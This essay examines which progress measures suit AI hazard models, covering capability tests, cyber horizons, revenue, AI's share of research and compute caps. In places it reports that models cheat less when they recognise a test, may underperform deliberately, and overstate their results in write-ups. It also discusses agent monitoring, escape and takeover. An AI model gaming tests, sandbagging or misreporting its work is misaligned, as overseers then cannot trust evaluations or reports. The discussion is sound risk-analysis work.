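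A capability threshold, unlike a compute threshold, still applies when developers find ways to train models with less compute. But somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed it, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine this. The definitions also change. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the threat it was worried about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. If a hazard model used the number of thresholds crossed as its progress variable, these revisions could make AI appear to advance or retreat.

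### Sudden gains in dangerous skills

The best argument for testing dangerous skills directly is that they can improve suddenly while general scores rise smoothly. A small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing a whole attack. One cyber range built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has 32 steps. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time and has only one try completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. That rises to 19% if it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and to 72% at 99%. The jump comes not just from how the test is scored, because a real attacker also gains little from completing only most of the steps.

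Success rates on AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, jumped in this way. The network has stronger security controls than the earlier ranges, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every time, while the two Astra models, released in September and November, succeeded in every completed run. At the recent rate, Epoch AI's general index rises only two or three points in two months.

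GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But AISI had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start, so the result is a poor guide to how often an attack on a real company would succeed. The comparison between models is more informative if they all had the same head start.

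A second example comes from AI research. Anthropic's CoBench tests whether models can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic staff have already solved. Mowshowitz reports that an unreleased model, Model 2, scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On Anthropic's general index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. The contrast may be exaggerated, because Anthropic had removed the CoBench tasks that the earlier Mythos Preview could do reliably, and any of those that Model 2 would have failed no longer count against it.

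### How fast dangerous skills are growing

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI's latest estimate, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, is that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals.

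| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, made in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8× |
| AISI, made in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9× |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3× |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |

AISI's latest estimate of the doubling time for hacking skill stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. AISI calculates that METR's time horizons for general software tasks doubled every 4.2 months over a similar period. Hacking skill has therefore grown about as fast as general software skill, which weakens the case for tracking it separately, except to catch sudden jumps.

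Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than AISI's trend predicted. AISI can't say by how much, because only six of its tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. It did this within AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. AISI's estimates are useful for comparing models over time, but they understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could do.

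Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. These benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit a flaw in software. Attackers also have to find the flaw, and Epoch AI considers it unclear how much the model improves on that task. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered selected organisations up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws with the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In the heavily checked program curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

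Mythos Preview is weaker evidence than Zero Energy that dangerous capabilities can jump without a jump in general ability, since it was also about five months ahead of trend on Anthropic's general index. That is well within Epoch AI's interval, so hacking and general ability may have jumped together. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, sees no break in the overall trend after accounting for the model's larger size, but thinks its cyber abilities crossed a dangerous threshold, which can happen even when progress is steady.

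Evidence on biology is thinner and harder to turn into a growth rate. Mowshowitz mentions a study of 2025 models, cited by Anthropic, that found an uplift of 1.42 times. He is more worried about people gaining abilities they lacked altogether. A ratio can hide that difference. Raising a success rate from 40% to 57% is an uplift of 1.42 times, while raising it from 0.1% to 1% is an uplift of ten times, although the first change adds far more successes per attempt. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is undefined. Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that inadequate benchmarks and overestimating the need for hands-on skill may create a false sense of security.

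### Why capability is not hazard

A dangerous ability causes harm only if someone can use it, wants to use it and gets past the defences. A simple way to write this is

hazard = capability × access × intent × (1 − safeguards)

To get a rate per year, let capability be the chance that an attempt succeeds if nothing stops it. Access is the number of people who can use the model, intent is the number of attempts per user per year, and safeguards is the share of attempts that filters, monitoring and other defences stop. In this invented example, a company replaces its model with one that is twice as capable and also improves its filters:

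| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1% | 2% |
| Access | 1 million users | 1 million users |
| Intent | 1 attempt per 100,000 users a year | 1 attempt per 100,000 users a year |
| Safeguards | 90% | 98% |
| Hazard rate | 1% a year | 0.4% a year |

Capability doubles, but the hazard rate falls by 60% because the filters let through 2% of attempts instead of 10%. If the filters had gone from blocking 90% of attempts to blocking 95%, the hazard rate would have stayed the same.

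Risk can also rise without models becoming more capable, and something like this happened at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company ran these exchanges without its biological-weapons filters for eleven months. According to Mowshowitz, about 50,000 people took part, and the filters were off because the traffic was labeled "internal use". The models' capabilities had not increased, but one safeguard was missing for those users. Few of them are likely to have wanted a weapon, and Anthropic mainly worries that it may have other such gaps.

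Access can change just as much. Anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. In the example, an open-weight model with the old model's 1% capability, as many users and no working safeguards would have a hazard rate of 10% a year, 25 times that of the stronger closed model.

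Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) also suggests that capability alone is a poor guide to misuse. It presents notable cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a case of illicit distillation, involved its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. This could be because fewer people had access to those models, because their safeguards worked, or because Anthropic missed some cases.

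The factors are not independent. Mowshowitz argues that large states would be much more likely to attempt a biological weapon if they thought it would work, so intent may rise with capability. When the danger is the model itself, access in the formula means the systems the model can reach, and intent means its tendency to cause harm.

### More flaws, the same share exploited

The number of software flaws that attackers exploit can grow even when the percentage exploited stays the same. In a hypothetical example, researchers record 50,000 flaws one year and 100,000 the next, and attackers exploit 1.4% of them in both years, so the number exploited rises from 700 to 1,400.

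When the total doubles and the share exploited stays constant, the number exploited also doubles, in this case from 700 to 1,400. If the number had stayed at 700, the share would have fallen to 0.7%.

The number of exploited flaws could double without doubling the harm, because software makers can repair a flaw once they know about it, and a flaw used against one company counts the same as one used against thousands. A doubling is also much smaller than the recent growth in AI's cyber horizon, which is almost sixfold a year at AISI's latest doubling time. If exploitation only doubled over that year, a model that made hazard proportional to the horizon would overstate the increase about threefold. Counts of exploited flaws also mostly reflect ordinary crime and espionage, so they provide little evidence about the chance of a rare catastrophic attack.

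### Turning test results into a rate

A capability threshold gives only a yes or no, but a hazard model requires a rate. A modeller who knows that an AI model has crossed a threshold still can't tell whether the hazard rose from 0.1% to 0.2% a year or from 0.1% to 5%. The result is also the same whether the AI model barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it. Companies can reply that thresholds exist to trigger safeguards, and a yes or no is enough for that. A modeller can also use the underlying results, such as the difference in success rates from an uplift trial, instead of the yes or no.

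The tests also saturate. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has built harder ones since 2023, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. Less than eight months later, AISI announced that two models had solved Zero Energy. A saturated test still shows that a model has at least a certain level of skill, but it can't provide an upper limit on that skill, which anyone arguing that the hazard is low needs.

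Models may also recognise when someone is testing them. Mowshowitz describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to cheat for rewards. When the researchers presented a task as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less, and it often reasoned that not cheating was the desired behaviour. A model could hide a dangerous skill in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum recommends varying the prompts, comparing several kinds of test and checking whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance. These checks help, but success at a task remains stronger evidence of ability than failure is of inability, because a model can fail deliberately.

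Each dangerous-capability test covers one threat, while a hazard model usually needs a total. Hazard rates for separate threats can be added together, but test results cannot, because they use different units, such as minutes of cyber horizon and percentage points of biological uplift. Somebody has to choose weights that convert each result into a chance of catastrophe. Suppose the cyber hazard grows sixfold and the others stay the same. The total rises by half if cyberattacks made up 10% of it originally, but grows to 5.5 times its original size if they made up 90%. A total built only from Anthropic's core catastrophic threats would give cyberattacks no weight, because Anthropic does not include them, a choice Mowshowitz finds odd.

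### Judgement in company risk reports

Companies have had to fill these gaps with judgement. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, recount that when Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it called this a "precautionary and provisional action". *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, explains that Anthropic now puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. Anthropic still rated catastrophic risk from that model as low, but it had to use judgement because the model had saturated many of the tests.

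Outside reviewers have not always accepted these judgements. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this rating. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, before automating it fully.

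Anthropic raised two other risk ratings from "very low" to "low" in its next report, in August. According to Mowshowitz's blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its rating for misaligned AI, and it raised the one for known chemical and biological weapons after finding the gap in its filters. Neither change came from a new capability test result. Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before, because its best tests had saturated. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's report does not strictly define "low" or "very low", so a modeller can't convert the ratings into rates.

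For new biological weapons, however, Anthropic did give numbers, which Mowshowitz summarises. It puts the chance that a given group tries to develop such a weapon at 1–10%, that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each group. The overall estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten such groups.

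The top of that range is about 0.2% a year, twice the hazard rate that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for all present dangers combined. The bottom is 400 times lower. Mowshowitz thinks even the top is too low, partly because he considers accidental release more likely than Anthropic does. Capability tests mainly help estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, and estimates of that chance account for a factor of ten in the range. The remaining factor of 40 comes from guesses about whether people will try to build such a weapon and whether they will use it.

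## Economic output and the work AI does

Capability tests measure what AI could do, but not how much people use it or for what. Economic measures count what AI earns, produces or does in practice. Economists who study catastrophic risk often start with output because their growth models already include it, but AI can become more dangerous without increasing output.

### How much danger growth can justify

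Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published in 2024, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. The AI raises consumption at a rate of g a year and carries a constant hazard rate of δ. After T years, consumption per person has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). Society should stop when the lives it puts at risk in another year are worth as much as another year's growth, which happens when

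v(c) = g ÷ δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000.

Suppose that g is 10% and δ is 1%, figures that Jones chose for illustration. The ratio is then 10, so society should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How much richer people must become first depends on γ, the rate at which extra consumption loses value:

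| γ | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of AI use | Risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If δ is 2% instead, the ratio is 5. This is below 6, so society should never start for any of these values of γ.

In a second version of the model, all the risk comes at the moment society adopts the AI. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10% and γ is 2, Jones finds that a risk of up to 4.9% is worth taking. Even if AI made consumption infinite overnight, the limit would rise only to 7.1%, because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1. Longer lives raise the limit far more, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit with 10% growth would be 29%.

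The first version in effect uses output as its progress variable. Both consumption and cumulative risk depend on T, so

X = (δ ÷ g) × ln(c ÷ c₀)

where c₀ is consumption at the start. With Jones's figures, every doubling of consumption adds about 0.07 to cumulative risk. This assumes that AI's benefits arrive together with its dangers. If AI already carried a risk of 1% a year while growth was still at its usual 2%, the ratio would be 2, and society should stop at once. Growth would have to exceed 6% a year to justify continuing.

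### A hazard that rises with consumption

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put consumption into the hazard rate itself. They imagine an AI that runs the economy and fails to control the side effects of growth. In one version,

δ = ε × ln(C)

where C is consumption and ε is a constant. Steady exponential growth then adds the same amount to the hazard every year. Extinction is eventually certain, and if C starts at 1, the expected time until it happens is √(π ÷ (2εg)). With ε at 0.001, that is about 177 years if consumption grows by 5% a year, but only 72 years if it grows by 30%. Faster growth cannot help in this model because there is no safer stage to reach.

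Growiec and Prettner also calculate the largest immediate extinction risk a planner would accept to raise annual growth from 1.75% to 30%. With a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept a 45% risk if γ is 1, but only 0.28% if γ is 1.5. (They write the smaller figure as 0.0028% in the text, but their table gives a probability of 0.0028.) They conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety.

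The 0.28% figure depends heavily on the choice of units. In their formula, life has no value at subsistence consumption, which they define as C = 1. Their tables match the formula only if people today consume about 47,000 times that much. This looks like annual consumption in dollars, with subsistence at a dollar a year. When γ is 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with 6 times in Jones's model. With Jones's value, people would start with consumption at 16 times subsistence, and the acceptable risk would be about 16%. That is still lower than the 59% the same correction gives when γ is 1, but the case for avoiding almost any risk would be much weaker.

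### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad objects to Aschenbrenner's 2020 model because he thinks technology is a more likely source of the worst risks than consumption. His objection applies to any model in which hazard rises with consumption. The *Summary* of his paper explains that the risk of bioterrorism, for example, grows with people's ability to make and spread biological material. A society that halved its consumption but kept its laboratories would still have that ability.

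Thorstad also doubts that spending more on safety would necessarily reduce the risk. Protecting the Earth from asteroids, for example, would require technology to deflect them, but mining companies and armed forces would probably use it too, which could make an impact more likely. If safety spending doesn't work, the danger may not fall as societies get richer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's revised model answers the first objection by separating technology from consumption. With the values in their simulation, the hazard is proportional to A × x², and the difference is easy to see:

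| Technology, A | Share consumed, x | Consumption, A × x | Relative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 25 |

The societies in the first and last rows consume the same amount, but one faces twice the hazard of the other. Consumption alone therefore can't determine the hazard in this model.

This is only a partial answer for AI, because A is still the most that society could consume, and a cheap machine for making viruses might barely change that maximum. The revision also assumes that giving up consumption provides enough safety. Thorstad questions this assumption in his second objection.

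### What output shows that tests miss

Economic output is measured in dollars, so its ratios are meaningful, unlike those of index scores. After correcting for inflation, $200 billion of output is twice $100 billion. Output also reflects the work AI does outside tests. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave tasks from its own work to six models, including the two at the top of its capability index, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

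Revenue is also hard to fake, because a developer can't easily persuade thousands of companies to keep paying for something useless. In a spring 2026 newsletter article, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game.

For some dangers, output may be the best measure available. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push companies into handing over decisions to AI, because those that keep slower human managers will lose business. They also describe a future in which AI stops working and people cannot run the economy without it. Both dangers depend on how much of the economy relies on AI, and even a very capable model creates no such reliance if nobody uses it. A modeller would therefore need AI's share of output or of decisions.

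### Danger before revenue

Other dangers may not show up in economic output beforehand. An AI model that escapes from a laboratory before its release has brought in no revenue. A terrorist who uses an AI model to design a pathogen may have paid for only one subscription. In these cases, a hazard model based on output would register the danger only after the catastrophe, when output collapsed.

Revenue also depends on which models customers choose, which often aren't the most capable ones. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) relays figures from a Financial Times story of the same name. A company's revenue can therefore rise quickly because customers are buying more of its older or smaller models. That growth may matter for misuse and dependence, but it is little evidence of the risk from the strongest model.

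Falling prices can hide AI progress when output is measured by spending. Todd gives the example of an hour of coding work that costs $30 from a person and $0.30 from an AI. If AI took over 1,000 hours of this work, spending on it would fall from $30,000 to $300. If customers then ordered 50 times as much work, spending would still be $15,000, half the original amount. Statisticians can correct for the fall in price, but only if they can tell that the AI's work is equivalent to the person's.

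Prices can also rise for reasons unrelated to capability. Todd reports that the price of renting computing power rose by 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. If AI companies pass such an increase on to their customers, revenue can grow without AI doing any more work.

### Growth from 2% to sixteenfold

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. AI companies' revenue is growing much faster. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year, largely because Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI, had become a larger share of the total.

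Revenue growth rates measured over a few months are volatile. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first quarter of 2026, according to Todd. Willison's figures show its annualised revenue rising from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, or about sevenfold a year. A hazard model that used Anthropic's revenue growth to measure the speed of AI progress would therefore show a dramatic slowdown by the summer.

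AI revenue is still too small to have much effect on total output. OpenAI's annualised revenue was just over $40 billion in August, so the two companies together earned about $105 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of world output. If that grew fivefold in a year without replacing any other spending, it would add about a third of 1% to world output. So GDP could look almost normal even while AI was expanding very fast.

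Another measure is the capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, counting all AI chips sold to date. The chips' total computing power grew only 2.6-fold, and the difference is largely because newer chips are better suited to running agents. Epoch AI expects growth in capacity to slow. The estimate covers how much work the chips could do, so it would keep rising even if many of them were idle.

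The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in 2025, measures the quality of that work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

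| Measure | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| US output per person | average year since the 1870s | 1.02× |
| Frontier AI companies' revenue | 2025 | 4.7× |
| Capacity to run AI agents | year to mid-2026 | 4.6× |
| Best score on the Remote Labor Index | October 2025 to November 2026 | 16.5× |

If the hazard were proportional to one of these measures, it would have risen by 2% in a year or by a factor of more than 16 in thirteen months, depending on the measure. The faster growth can't continue, because the score cannot exceed 100%, which is only 2.4 times Fable 5.2's score. A model that used the percentage directly would therefore show almost no further progress once agents could do nearly every project, although they might still be getting faster, cheaper and more dangerous.

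### More actions, more chances to go wrong

A hazard model can use the amount of work AI does more directly, as a count of the occasions on which something could go wrong. If each agent action has the same small chance of causing a disaster, 4.6 times as many actions mean 4.6 times the hazard. Better models or monitoring would lower the chance per action, so a modeller needs both that chance and the number of actions.

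Anthropic has published some figures on how it monitors its AI agents. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the company analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026. A monitoring system that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week. People see only the 50 or so with the highest priority.

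Human attention is scarce elsewhere in the company too. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If agent hours grow another 4.6-fold and the number of employees doesn't change, people will be able to check a much smaller share of the work. The hazard could then grow faster than the number of actions, unless automated monitoring improves enough to compensate.

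### When the work is AI research

AI's share of AI research differs from most other output measures, which describe what AI has already achieved, because this research makes the next models more capable. In a hazard model, this share affects dA/dt, the speed of progress, and so influences both transition risk and how soon more dangerous models arrive. Whether this feedback sustains itself depends on r, the ratio of efficiency gains to research inputs.

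Anthropic published its estimate in September 2026. According to IT之家, the company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, AI does most of the work from a general instruction and a person only supervises.

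By this method, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

Claude was judging Claude, which is an obvious weakness. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, which would help. The rise may also look more sudden than it was, because a task counts only once AI leads it rather than collaborates on it. If Claude was close to leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have made them all count. The list of tasks comes from July, so it may also be a poor guide to what staff were doing in February.

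Even an accurate share would not give the speed of research. If the tasks AI leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1 ÷ (1 − share) times as fast. That is 1.35 times at 26%, 2 times at 50%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%, so the last few percentage points matter far more than the first 26. The speed-up at Anthropic is probably larger than 1.35 times, because AI also helps with tasks it doesn't lead. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company considered its research significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast. METR later estimated that Anthropic's capability scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before.

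Measures based on code have the same problem. The Next Web's June 2026 article *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives one such measure, but writing code is only part of research. In the discussion of a LessWrong post by Kwa, a METR researcher, one participant says that a team can test more product ideas when code is easier to produce, but finds good ones only about as often as before. If coding takes half of a project's time and the other half can't be shortened, even instant coding would only double the pace.

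Choosing what to do next may be a better test of research ability. In an experiment described by The Next Web, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This rise was much slower than the rise in AI-led work, though the two percentages measure different things.

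Researchers also disagree about how much productivity gains speed up overall progress. Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview, and the company estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain of about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain multiplies that pace by 1.3 on Anthropic's figure and by 1.8 on Redwood's. With a speed exponent of ζ = 2, the hazard rate rises 1.7-fold in the first case and 3.3-fold in the second.

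AI did much worse on a direct test of invention than one might expect from Anthropic's 26%. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models could therefore be useful to a research team while contributing few new methods. They also overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a reason to be wary of any index that relies on AI to assess its own work. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that they could have invented it.

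## The same slowdown under each measure

AI progress sped up in 2026 by some measures but not by others, and the likely errors of a hazard model depend on which measure it uses.

| Measure | Latest growth | Faster in 2026? | How it errs as a guide to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5× a year | No sign of it | Too low: misses better methods and longer reasoning |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.6× to 10× a year, depending on the estimate | Probably, but not measured | Either way: measured on general tasks, not dangerous ones |
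| Effective compute | About 26× a year to 2025 | Not measured | Too low: misses the spread of existing abilities |
| Pretraining loss (OpenAI) | Falls by 0.156 a year | Yes, four to ten times as fast | Too low: misses reinforcement learning |
| Capability index | About 14 points a year in public, 29 inside Anthropic | Only in Anthropic's own scores | Too late: public scores miss unreleased models |
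| Time horizon | Doubles every 131 days | Unclear, for lack of long tasks | Either way: covers only software tasks |
| Cyber time horizon | 5.9× a year | Probably: new models beat the trend | Too high if safeguards improve, too low if models hide skills |
| AI companies' revenue | 4.7× in 2025 | Yes, about 8× a year in early 2026 | Too low before release, too high for harmless uses |
| AI-led share of Anthropic's research | From under 1% to 26% in six months | Yes | Either way: tracks the speed of progress, not its level |

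A modeller who looked only at training compute or Epoch AI's public index would have seen no acceleration in 2026. The evidence for acceleration comes mostly from inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and METR reports that even Anthropic's researchers are very unsure how to interpret it.

### Halving the growth of compute

Suppose that governments cap the growth of training compute so that it doubles each year instead of growing fourfold, the low end of Epoch AI's range. This halves its yearly growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so a modeller who measures progress by the logarithm of training compute will record a slowdown of 50%.

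A modeller who uses effective compute also counts algorithmic efficiency, which the cap does not directly limit. If efficiency grows threefold a year, it adds 1.58 doublings:

- without the cap: 2 + 1.58 = 3.58 doublings a year
- with the cap: 1 + 1.58 = 2.58 doublings a year

This is a slowdown of 28%. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the slowdown is only 22%. A capability index should slow by about as much as effective compute, because its score rises with the logarithm of effective compute. Revenue might not change for months, since customers would keep using the models they already have.

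Without the cap, the earlier stretch of progress lasts four years at a hazard rate of 1% a year. With the cap, it lasts eight years in the compute model and about five and a half in the effective-compute model. As before, slower progress raises the total risk of the stretch if the speed exponent ζ is below 1 and lowers it if ζ is above 1. This assumes that safeguards improve in step with AI.

Suppose instead that safeguards improve with calendar time. The danger doubles with each year's worth of progress at the old speed, and safeguards halve it every calendar year. Without the cap, the two cancel out and the hazard rate stays at 1% a year. With the cap, the danger grows more slowly while safeguards improve as fast as before.

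| Safeguards | ζ | No cap | Cap, compute model | Cap, effective-compute model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In step with AI | 0 | 4% | 8% | 5.5% |
| In step with AI | 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| In step with AI | 2 | 4% | 2% | 2.9% |
| By the calendar | 0 | 4% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| By the calendar | 1 | 4% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| By the calendar | 2 | 4% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

In every row, the cap helps in both models or in neither, and the choice of measure changes only the size of the effect. Changing the assumption about safeguards reverses the result. With ζ = 0, the cap is harmful if safeguards improve in step with AI and helpful if they improve with calendar time.

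The choice of measure can also determine whether the cap raises or lowers total risk. If safeguards cut the hazard by 27% a year instead of 50%, with ζ = 0 and everything else the same, total risk is 9.4% without the cap. With the cap, it is 9.1% in the compute model and 9.7% in the effective-compute model. A short delay mainly adds exposure, while a longer one gives safeguards enough time to make up for it. The two models disagree on whether the cap reduces risk only if safeguards cut the hazard by about 26% to 30% a year.

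### Efficiency research needs chips

The effective-compute model assumes that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate under the cap. But researchers test new methods by running experiments, so a cap that also covers experiments will slow efficiency gains. In Tadepalli's formula, the pace of software progress rises with research compute to the power of 0.45. If research compute also doubles each year instead of quadrupling, after one year it will be half what it would have been without the cap. Software progress will then be 27% slower, and effective compute will grow 40% more slowly, compared with 28% if efficiency gains had continued at the same rate. After two years, research compute will be a quarter of what it would have been, and the slowdown in effective compute will reach 48%, so the two models will nearly agree.

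Tadepalli has another reason to think research compute matters. Tadepalli attributes less than 50% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, compared with METR's estimate of about 80%. The estimate is lower because it allows for a company's strong incentive to buy more chips for experiments when its researchers become more productive. This strengthens the case for limits on research compute.

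A cap that covers only the final training runs could have the opposite effect. In its reply to OpenAI, as Lorica summarises it, Anthropic warns that laboratories could use the time they gain under a pretraining limit to find better ways to train. If this raised efficiency growth from threefold to sixfold a year, it would add one doubling a year, replacing the one the cap removed. Effective compute would then grow as fast as before the cap, but the compute model would still show a 50% slowdown.

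### What happens when the cap ends

A temporary limit can create an overhang, unused potential that builds up under the limit and that developers can release quickly once it ends. Suppose the cap lasts two years and manufacturers keep making chips at the old rate. Training runs will then be a quarter of the size they would have been, and developers will have the chips to make up the difference immediately. They may also have algorithms that save little compute in small runs but much more in large ones, like those in Davidson's example.

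The risk from catching up depends on how quickly it happens. The next table gives the total risk over the same stretch of progress, using the effective-compute model with ζ = 2 and safeguards that improve in step with AI.

| What happens after two years | Total risk |
|---|---|
| There was never a cap | 4.0% |
| Progress returns to its old speed | 3.6% |
| Developers catch up within a year | 4.5% |
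| Developers catch up within three months | 5.4% |

During the two years of the cap, AI makes 1.44 years' worth of progress at a risk of 1.04%, a saving of 0.40 percentage points. When the cap ends, developers are 0.56 years behind. To catch up in three months, they have to advance at about 3.2 times the old speed. With ζ = 2, this multiplies the hazard rate by more than ten, and the spike adds 1.80 percentage points of risk, over four times what the cap saved. Three months is plausible because outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take about that long.

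With ζ = 1, the total is 4% in every row. With ζ = 0, the spike adds nothing to the total, but the cap doesn't lower it either, because developers who catch up fully still finish the stretch after four years. If safeguards improve with calendar time, a temporary cap still helps at ζ = 0, because AI is less advanced on each date until developers catch up. The total is then 3.6% even if they catch up in three months.

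A policy that limits speed therefore needs a rule for how it ends. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that it would be a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position. He sees pacing as different because governments can keep adjusting the speed. In the example, they could let training runs grow fourfold a year again without also allowing a sudden fourfold jump. This would keep the total at 3.6%, but governments would have to keep enforcing the limit while companies had idle chips and rivals to beat.

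### Compute reallocation

Larsen and Dean propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to research on making AI more capable. In their example, this share falls from 64% to 19%. Most of the difference goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for research that does not improve capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to put a more lasting policy in place.

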